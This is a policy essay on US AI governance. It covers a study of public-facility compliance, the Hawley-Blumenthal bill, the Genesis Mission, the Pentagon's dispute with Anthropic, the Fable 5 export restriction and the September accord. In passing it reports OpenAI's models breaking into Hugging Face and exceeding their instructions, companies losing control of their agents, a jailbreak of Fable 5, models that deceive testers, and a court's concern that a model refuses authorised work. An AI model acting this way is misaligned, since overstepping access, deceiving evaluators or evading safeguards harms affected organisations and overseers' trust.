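Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because secrecy and war planning affect every decision. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) examines whether governments are also lenient with themselves in routine matters. It compares public and private facilities that did the same work under the same American environmental laws.

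They expected public bodies to break the rules more often than companies, for two reasons. Public bodies find it harder to comply, because a company can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while the manager of a city waterworks has to persuade politicians to raise the rates. Public bodies also have less to fear from punishment. A regulator can fine a company until it closes, but it could hardly shut down the Navy, and a fine on a public hospital takes money from the people it serves.

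Public bodies also have powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company, lost a series of court cases over environmental objections to its Tellico Dam. Congress then exempted the dam from the environmental laws at issue.

For air pollution, Konisky and Teodoro used federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For drinking water, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. They adjusted for size, previous violations, local poverty and other factors.

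| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation of air pollution rules in a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious violation of air pollution rules in a year | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures by water utilities to test or report properly | 29% more | Yes |
| Any penalty for breaking air pollution rules | 1% less likely | No |
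| Fine for breaking air pollution rules | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against a water utility that broke the rules | 3% less likely | No |

A result is statistically significant if it would rarely arise by chance. Some of the percentages are relative increases, so the absolute differences are smaller. In a typical year about 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke an air pollution rule, so "9% more likely" means roughly one extra offender for every hundred facilities.

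Public and private owners also differ in ways the records might not capture, since public hospitals and utilities often take on work that nobody else wants. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other kind of facility that reported under the air pollution law, public ones still did worse, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that regulators punish public bodies more gently is weaker than the evidence that public bodies break more rules, because two of the three results on punishment could be due to chance.

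The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited the study in a complaint about rules that apply to companies but not to government, such as federal funding requirements for pension schemes. Konisky himself warned against drawing simplistic conclusions from it, in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Most of the public facilities he studied obeyed the law most of the time. If a public cloud service for AI researchers complied with rules about as well as an American city's water utility, it would probably need closer inspection than a private one, but that would not be a good reason to oppose it.

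A national AGI project would differ from most of the public facilities that Konisky and Teodoro studied. Only 15 of their 346 public power plants were federal, and the head of a national project could probably ask the president for an exemption, which the manager of a county hospital cannot do. If a regulator closed the project, nothing would replace it, and its sponsors would say that every delay helped China. These pressures are stronger versions of the ones Konisky and Teodoro describe, so the gap they measured would probably be larger for a national project.

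The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal wrote in 1977 that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation "may be incompatible". They thought that people who wanted strong regulation might have to leave the running of enterprises to the private sector. The environmental evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, but the evidence from the weapons plants nearly does.

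### Whether AI rules cover the state's own systems

The European Union's AI Act applies to public authorities as well as companies, but it exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company makes them. The exemption ends if a police force or civilian ministry starts using the system. The act also largely excludes research and development on a model before it reaches the market. A European government could therefore train an extremely capable model in its own laboratory and use it only for defence without falling under the act.

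The EU's member states insisted on keeping control of national security. Armed forces have their own laws and courts, but those laws were not designed to catch a model that deceives its testers. Even for civilian uses, each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public bodies. As a result, public offenders could be less likely to be penalised than private ones, as Konisky and Teodoro found.

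The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It is stricter with governments than with companies, since countries must apply it to their public authorities but can choose how to deal with private firms. Yet it excludes national defence and lets governments exempt work that protects national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law and their own democratic institutions.

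In April 2025, the White House budget office issued rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI. They cover "high-impact" uses, where a system's output is a main basis for decisions that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their effects, monitor them and keep people in charge. They had a year to comply. Each agency checks its own compliance, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement. National security systems are exempt.

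These rules suit a benefits office that uses software to spot fraud, but they have little to do with whether a government laboratory should train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. State laws wouldn't fill the gap, because American states generally can't regulate the federal government without the consent of Congress.

Secrecy makes all these exemptions matter more. Senator Glenn wanted a stronger nuclear board because he doubted that publicity could keep a department in check when most of its problems were classified. In 1985 the contractor Du Pont described 30 serious accidents at the Savannah River weapons reactors in South Carolina in a memo, but the public first heard about them three years later, when Congress released it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in the month it became known, and Hugging Face was also free to talk about it. If the model had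 belonged to a classified government project, officials could have kept the details secret, and Hugging Face might never have learned who was responsible.

Classified work can still receive some scrutiny. Inspectors can hold security clearances, as the nuclear board's staff do, and congressional committees can meet in private. But far fewer people can look for mistakes, and those who find one cannot ask the public for support.

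### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed to put AI testing in the Department of Energy. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the department 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the July FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released such a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

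The bill would let a developer release its model once it had joined the programme and supplied what officials asked for. It does not let the department block a model for failing a test. The programme would give the developer a report on the risks and, within 360 days, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing requirements. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

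The bill would also require the programme to draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The officials who inspect AI companies would therefore also consider whether the state should own them, though this would not authorise anyone to take over a company. Because those officials could already demand the companies' model weights, a cautious developer might wonder whether the department wanted the weights only for inspection.

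The choice of department is understandable, because its laboratories have some of the world's fastest computers, staff with security clearances and long experience of testing weapons without revealing how they work. A new agency would take years to acquire all that. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from MIRI, which also published Barnett and Scher's report, welcomes the bill as a foundation for preventing catastrophe and finds only small faults in it.

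But the department also promotes AI. It runs the Genesis Mission, and Secretary Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as War on the Rocks notes. The person in charge of judging whether a model was dangerous would therefore have publicly committed to winning the race. The bill would not require the evaluators to report to anyone outside his department except Congress, and much of their testing would be classified.

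The evaluators might not test the government's own models. The bill's duties fall on any "person" who develops an advanced system for interstate or foreign commerce, and American courts normally presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. A model the department built for its own use would probably be exempt on both counts. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that names federal agencies and their contractors. It has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 and would then have to be reintroduced.

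The rival bills that rely on the Commerce Department have a milder form of the same problem. Commerce does not run a large AI research programme, so it would have less to lose from a bad test result.

### Remedies, and the danger of too much caution

The most obvious remedy is to separate the regulator from the promoter, and the nuclear industry's experience suggests that this works slowly. Separation is also harder to achieve than it was in 1974. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies. Congress can no longer give such protection to members of commissions that exercise executive power, according to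 the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*.

A new AI regulator could still have its own staff, budget and legal duties. But if the president also ran a national project, he could dismiss a regulator who tried to stop it. That would resemble the Atomic Energy Commission after 1961, when safety officials worked separately from the reactor builders but both groups answered to the same people. Members of a board that only gives advice might keep their protection from dismissal, since the board exercises less power. Congress would then have to choose between a board that can give orders and one whose members the president can't easily fire.

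The courts and Congress are harder for a president to control. The environmental groups in Tennessee, for example, sued the Energy Department without needing its permission. Congress could apply AI safety rules to federal projects and their contractors, let people who are harmed sue, and allow judges to examine classified evidence in private. It could also require a project to stop automatically if it missed a safety condition, so that officials would need Congress's permission to continue.

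Critics of the NRC think separation went too far. A regulator responsible only for safety gets blamed for an accident but not for a plant that is never built, even if a coal plant pollutes the air instead. It may therefore keep adding requirements long after they stop being worthwhile. The timing seems to support the critics, since American utilities ordered no new reactors for decades after 1978 and cancelled every order they had placed after 1974.

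The regulator was only one cause. Offenhauer mentions the high cost of nuclear power, public alarm and the unsolved problem of waste. Opponents had already learned, before the NRC existed, to use licensing hearings to delay plants. When the NRC did license two new reactors in 2012, at Vogtle in Georgia, the review took nearly four years and construction more than eleven.

In 2026 the NRC is trying to move faster with fewer people. Its staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to GAO figures cited in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article that defends the changes. The agency recently approved construction of a new type of small reactor in 14 months, which the article compares with a 36-month estimate from when the agency was larger. Most of the people the GAO consulted were not worried about safety, but the GAO considered it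 too soon to judge the new methods. The faster approval shows that some of the old delay was avoidable, but not that the reactor, which nobody has built yet, is safe.

Congress can discourage excessive caution without returning to a dual mandate. It told the nuclear weapons board to consider whether its recommendations were technically and economically feasible, and a deadline such as the 30 days in the American AI Security Act would limit how long an AI regulator could delay. Some of the NRC's savings are riskier. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told senators that if the Department of Energy tests a new reactor fuel, the NRC plans to use the department's data instead of repeating the work. He promised a rigorous review, but FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that he did not directly answer when senators asked how the agency would check that the data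 were valid.

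## What has the Genesis Mission built, and what rules bind it?

The Department of Energy, which Hawley and Blumenthal want to put in charge of testing frontier models, already runs the Genesis Mission, the closest thing the United States has to a national AI programme. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025. Its director is Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science. The country spends about $1 trillion a year on research and development, and Gil wants to double what it gets for that money within a decade, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

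### A shared platform for scientists

Under the White House order, the energy secretary must build an American Science and Security Platform. It combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. A chemist looking for a better catalyst, for example, could have an AI agent search old results and suggest candidates. Simulations on a government supercomputer would narrow the list, a robotic laboratory would make and test the remaining candidates, and the results would go back into the model before the next round.

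Political appointees run the programme. Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) lists Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as overall leader, with Energy Secretary Chris Wright responsible for carrying it out and Gil in charge within the department. The order gives no role to an outside board.

In its first year the department unveiled the platform and made hundreds of datasets usable by AI. Gil admits that a huge amount of data still needs this work and that many scientific instruments need upgrading, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The department also chose 297 research projects from more than 5,000 proposals. Most started only this summer, so it is too early to judge the programme by its discoveries.

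The projects belong to a list of national challenges, which grew from 26 in February to 33 in July. The challenges include childhood cancer, cheaper electricity and faster design of nuclear weapons parts.

### Scientific models, not frontier models

There is no sign that the Genesis Mission trains frontier general-purpose models. The order calls for "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models for one field, such as biology or materials. Gil has complained that people focus too much on the AI. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, he described the programme as "AI for something — for science, for engineering".

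The grants are also far too small for frontier training. A small team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. The 12 large teams that won grants in October share $159 million, or about $13 million each over three years. Aschenbrenner expected a single training cluster to cost more than $100 billion.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes the October grants as advancing "Super Intelligence" for science. One of them will pay for a "Super Intelligence" platform that maps underground reservoirs for geothermal energy. This is not the kind of system that Sanders and Casar want to ban, though the department's wording makes that harder to see.

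*The Genesis Mission* (2026), the Department of Energy's call for proposals, describes one part of the programme, the Transformational AI Models Consortium, as building "foundational, self-improving AI models for science". This probably means models that improve as new experimental results arrive, not AI systems that design their own successors. But the department should be able to explain which it is funding, since Trahan's revised bill covers the second kind.

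### The money after a year

| Sum | What it is | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | Commitments from over 15 federal agencies | Partly depends on budgets that Congress has not passed |
| $2.5 billion | Computing, model access and other help from companies | Pledged |
| $1.2 billion | The president's request for the Energy Department's new AI and quantum office | Both chambers rejected it |
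| About $468 million | Ceiling on Genesis work in three Energy Department offices | In a Senate committee's draft |

The $5 billion that the White House announced in July in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) includes both available money and planned spending. The Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), but Congress has not yet passed a budget for fiscal 2027.

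Most of the companies' contribution is not cash. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that Nvidia had pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Much of the total is computing credits and model access, which the companies price themselves, so it probably costs them much less than $2.5 billion to provide.

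The president wanted the $1.2 billion for several AI supercomputers. That request covered a single office, while the Senate's $468 million ceiling covers Genesis work in three, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. Still, the gap suggests that Congress likes the programme but is less keen to fund it. The Senate committee's draft would give the Energy Department $54.2 billion in total, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*, so Genesis would get less than 1% of the department's money.

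Congress had not settled the matter by 4 December. Temporary funding at last year's level runs out at midnight on 11 December, and negotiators were discussing another extension of about three months, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). With another extension, the department may have to choose which teams get three more years of funding before it knows its budget, because it planned for its small-team grants to end on 31 March 2027.

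The new Congress would then write the budget. Gil wants it to pass a bipartisan law making the mission permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). The programme is now based on an executive order, which the next president could revoke.

### Rules for grants, and none for gifts

The order covers security at length but not the safety of AI models. Officials must protect the platform under federal rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. They must also vet outside users, who have to obey privacy and export-control law. But the word "safety" does not appear, and the order does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities before putting it on the platform. The energy secretary's yearly report to the president must cover the platform's users, partnerships and scientific results, but it need not mention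 accidents or misuse.

The order is also only an instruction to officials. Under its last section, the public has no right to enforce it against the government in court.

The department's call for proposals sets firmer duties for teams that accept grants. Companies must pay at least 20% of their own research costs. Teams must obey export controls, use no restricted nuclear data and do publishable work. Where practical, they must share their data and models with other authorised users on the platform. Applicants must also declare hazardous activities, such as building a high-containment biological laboratory.

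After six months, officials decide whether each small team has made enough progress towards "AI advantage", meaning evidence that AI makes the research faster or better. This review is a sensible way to avoid wasting money, but it tests whether a model is useful, not whether it is safe.

Donating computing power does not by itself subject a company to any of these duties. Members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, the partnership that pools these contributions, "intend to contribute" computing power, AI tokens and expertise, according to the department. A company that wants federal data must meet the security rules, but the order does not limit how it trains, tests or releases its own models. OpenAI pledged its $200 million three months after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and the order gave officials no reason to ask about the break-in.

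Gil says his teams use powerful AI to attack their own systems and then fix the weaknesses they find. That should help keep intruders out, but it may not show whether an AI agent already inside the platform would exceed its instructions, as OpenAI's models did in July.

The lack of safety rules matters most in biology, because research that helps cure a disease can sometimes help spread one. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, saw the order as a chance to modernise oversight of such work as AI and automated laboratories speed it up. The bills before Congress might not do that, because they aim mainly at the largest general-purpose models, and a specialised biology model could be dangerous after far less training. The department could act without Congress, since it already controls access to the platform. It could refuse to host a biological model until somebody had tested it for misuse.

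### The dispute over money for other science

Physicists and other scientists have a different complaint, that the Genesis Mission is taking money from other research. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting funds.

The most specific version of the charge comes from a weak source, the company blog of Granted AI. It claimed that some physics programmes would lose about a third of their 2026 budgets to Genesis even though Congress had refused to cut the department's Office of Science. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, a better source from the think tank Institute for Progress, found that most of the department's Genesis awards came from its regular budget or its laboratories' own research funds, and some from a 2025 budget law.

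Genesis therefore competes with other science for the same money. Whether that counts as diversion depends on the project. A fusion team that adds AI to its methods is still doing fusion research, but a particle physicist can still lose a grant to that team.

The president's budget proposals for 2027 give the critics a stronger argument. He asked for $7.1 billion for the Office of Science, 13% less than in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. The cut of about $1.1 billion is nearly as much as he wanted for the new AI and quantum office. He also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation from $8.8 billion to $4 billion. Liu (2026) reported in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed the Genesis grants but worried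 about the cut to the foundation.

On the day of the $5 billion announcement, Kratsios acknowledged that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If the country does less research as a result, doubling research productivity will produce a smaller gain.

### Why the mission fits easily with regulation

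The Genesis Mission could carry on almost unchanged if Congress passed the FRONTIER, MONITOR or SAFE AI Act. It isn't trying to reach AGI first, so it would lose little if a regulator held up a new commercial model for a month or two. It also leaves private developers in business, so a regulator would still have companies to regulate. Even the pause that Sanders and Casar propose would mainly keep it from getting newer models from its suppliers, unless one of its own models took 10²⁵ operations or more to train.

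That is good evidence against the idea that any public AI programme must weaken regulation. It is much weaker evidence about the project the U.S.-China commission wanted, whose whole purpose was to reach a goal before others did. The mission also has not yet had to operate under strict rules.

It could still make officials reluctant to enforce such rules. The companies have pledged more than five times what the Senate committee would let the three Energy Department offices spend on Genesis. If the Hawley-Blumenthal bill became law, the department would be judging the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google while relying on their donations. The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict because it collected royalties from the oil companies it regulated. The Commerce Department would also have a conflict, since its standards agency, which houses CAISI, is a Genesis partner.

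The politics could also turn against regulation. The order opens by describing a race for "global technology dominance" in AI, and Gil often cites China when arguing for more money. Officials who describe work on fusion and new materials as part of a race will find it easy to argue that safety tests slow the country down.

### Curing cancer instead of racing

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, wants to use the mission to change what the leading AI developers do. He accepts in Townhall that Americans have good reason to distrust these companies, which promised to end disease and then lost control of their agents. But he doesn't want Congress to stall development while China continues, and he thinks rule-making is too slow for superintelligence.

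Thayer proposes that President Trump follow the September accord with a second one, in which each frontier developer would promise to use at least 75% of its computing power to serve businesses, researchers and the public. He cites an estimate that they now use less than 40% this way, and says that most of the rest goes towards AI that builds its own successors. The outside evaluators from the first accord would check that companies kept the promise. The president would also direct the Genesis Mission towards curing cancer before his term ends in January 2029, with computing donated by the companies as a first contribution.

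The 75% rule would slow self-improvement only for a time. If a company now uses 60% of its computers for research and training, the accord would cut that share to 25%. But once the company had 2.4 times as many computers, it could do as much research and training as before. The rule would also be hard to check, because an AI agent that does research for its own developer runs on the same machines, in the same way, as one that serves a customer.

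The cancer deadline is even less realistic. Thayer admits that Richard Nixon and Joe Biden both promised great progress against cancer and did not deliver it. He thinks this time is different because the shortage may now be of computing rather than ideas. That could be true of finding new drugs, but companies still have to test them on patients, which usually takes years. Cancer is also many diseases, and the mission's existing challenge on childhood cancer alone covers hundreds of rare subtypes.

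Thayer presents his plan as an alternative to regulation because it needs no new agency or rules. But none of the four main bills would tell a company how to divide its computers between customers and research. Officials who did that would be setting the company's priorities, which is more like running a government programme than enforcing a safety standard. A company could legally refuse the president's request to sign, but the government is also its customer.

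## Has voluntary review of AI models in the United States become state control?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon, one of its customers, and lost far more than a contract. In June President Trump created a voluntary review of new AI models, and ten days later an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers. In September six companies signed safety promises at the White House. Congress passed no law on frontier AI in that time, so the government used powers it already had or asked companies to cooperate.

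### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had to accept a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security risk, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force. The limits were only contract terms, because Anthropic could not see or stop what the military did with Claude. Most of this history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

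In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also thought AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto over the military, and in January he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

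Both positions were reasonable, since a buyer can insist on a product without restrictions and a seller can decline to supply it. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

Instead, on 24 February, Hegseth issued his ultimatum, which expired at 5 p.m. on the 27th. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and also to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the label treats a company as a danger to national security and the act treats it as essential.

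Amodei refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Agencies outside the dispute soon complied. The next day, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

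### Two courts and two laws

Congress created the supply chain label in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage by an "adversary". It lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of those systems, but not out of other agencies or contractors' unrelated business. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no milder measure would work, and notify Congress.

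Hegseth's formal decision on 3 March relied on a four-page memo that Michael had written three days after the public announcement. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and said "I think we are very close here".

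Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The company can't reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked.

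The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and the company challenged that decision in the federal appeals court in Washington. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that under this act the risk can come from "any person", not only an adversary. On 25 September the court sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so officials could reasonably fear that it would refuse authorised work. The definition of risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

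The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. The Pentagon had skipped steps that the act requires before a ban, but the majority called this harmless. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

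The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, since all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests.

Both rulings are in force. Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

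Two days later the court had still not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May but cancelled the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The May draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a new model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners, while some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The signed version, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026).

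Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses secret tests of a model's hacking ability and a classified threshold to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model before everyone else. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

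The White House opens the order by crediting America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to burden companies with regulation, but says that advanced models raise new security problems on which agencies must work together. The voluntary review is meant to deal with those problems without creating new rules. Keeping the tests secret also serves a purpose, since publishing them would show hostile hackers which abilities worry American officials most. But secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company.

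The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but thought the institutions it built were significant. The order's ban on mandatory licensing covers only the section on frontier models. Another section preserves departments' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could still require a licence under export law, and it did so ten days later.

### The restriction on Fable 5

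On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring all foreign nationals from using it or a related model, Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, so the company couldn't comply by blocking access from other countries. It switched both models off for everyone.

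In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, which consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

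According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and that Anthropic had not taken them seriously. The administration didn't publish the letter or its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but officials could have answered its claim about other models without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

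The government did not publicly name its legal authority either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, the Commerce Department can tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials had regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China.

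American export law also treats giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States as an export, so the letter could cover Anthropic's own foreign employees. But nobody had applied the power this broadly before, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

The administration had previously taken the opposite approach to AI exports. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would scrap President Biden's AI export rule, saying the rule would burden companies.

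### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic added filters that blocked more hacking-related requests, so an older model had to handle some ordinary coding requests. It also promised the government access to future models before release, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fox Business could not establish which change had satisfied officials.

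Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order stating that it created no requirement for approval.

The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, but it went beyond ordinary regulation. A rule for every developer would have let Anthropic choose its own customers. Instead, for four days in June, a cabinet secretary decided which organisations could use its model, and he didn't publish his reasons for choosing them.

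Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations, but this cooperation had not protected it. With a formal licence, the company would at least have known before putting the model on sale that officials were satisfied.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers that name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The companies promised to:

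- monitor models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour during training and use, and stop them breaking into other systems
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- hire an independent auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the work

The accord creates no new legal requirements, but it leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators might later turn the promises into rules (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said he saw "tremendous self-policing" in the industry (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*).

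Each developer still decides which controls are good enough, and nobody has a clear duty to judge whether it has kept its promises. The Federal Trade Commission might step in, because it can act against companies that deceive customers, which could include a company that advertised an audit but never held one. The commission is reportedly already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. But since the Supreme Court's June ruling, the president can dismiss the commission's members without cause, so he could influence which promises it enforces.

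In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute still considers the accord a positive step in many ways. He welcomes the prospect of the industry setting its own standards.

### An unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. The administration had not published the resulting framework by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). It was unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, Britain's AI Security Institute might no longer be able to test a model like Fable 5 before release, which would remove one of the few official checks that the White House does not control.

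"De facto licensing" fairly describes how a cautious company would now behave. A developer can legally release a model without asking the government, but Anthropic's experience gives developers a strong reason to ask. Axios reported that OpenAI also went through government reviews of a model and called the reviews unsustainable.

The comparison with licensing has limits. Officials have openly forced only one company's models off the market, and that company had not refused a review. Officials also have much less influence over companies' research and training than over their releases. By December the government had something close to a veto over releases, but it was not running the companies.

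### Why companies comply without a law

| The government's role | What it did in 2026 | What officials had to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Stopped buying Claude and kept it out of contractors' defence work | Their reasons, in writing, with notice to Congress |
| Export controller | Required a licence for any foreigner to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Very little, in a private letter |
| Security partner | Offered to test new models and help choose who gets them early | Nothing in public |

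Each of these powers has an ordinary purpose, but together they make it risky to turn down a voluntary request. The June order allows a developer to refuse to let the government see its next model. But the Commerce Department could restrict the model after its release, the Pentagon could stop buying from the company, and officials could favour a rival's model for defending power stations and banks. Officials would not have to threaten any of this, because the developer could remember what had happened to Anthropic.

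Michael, now vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said more directly that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute.

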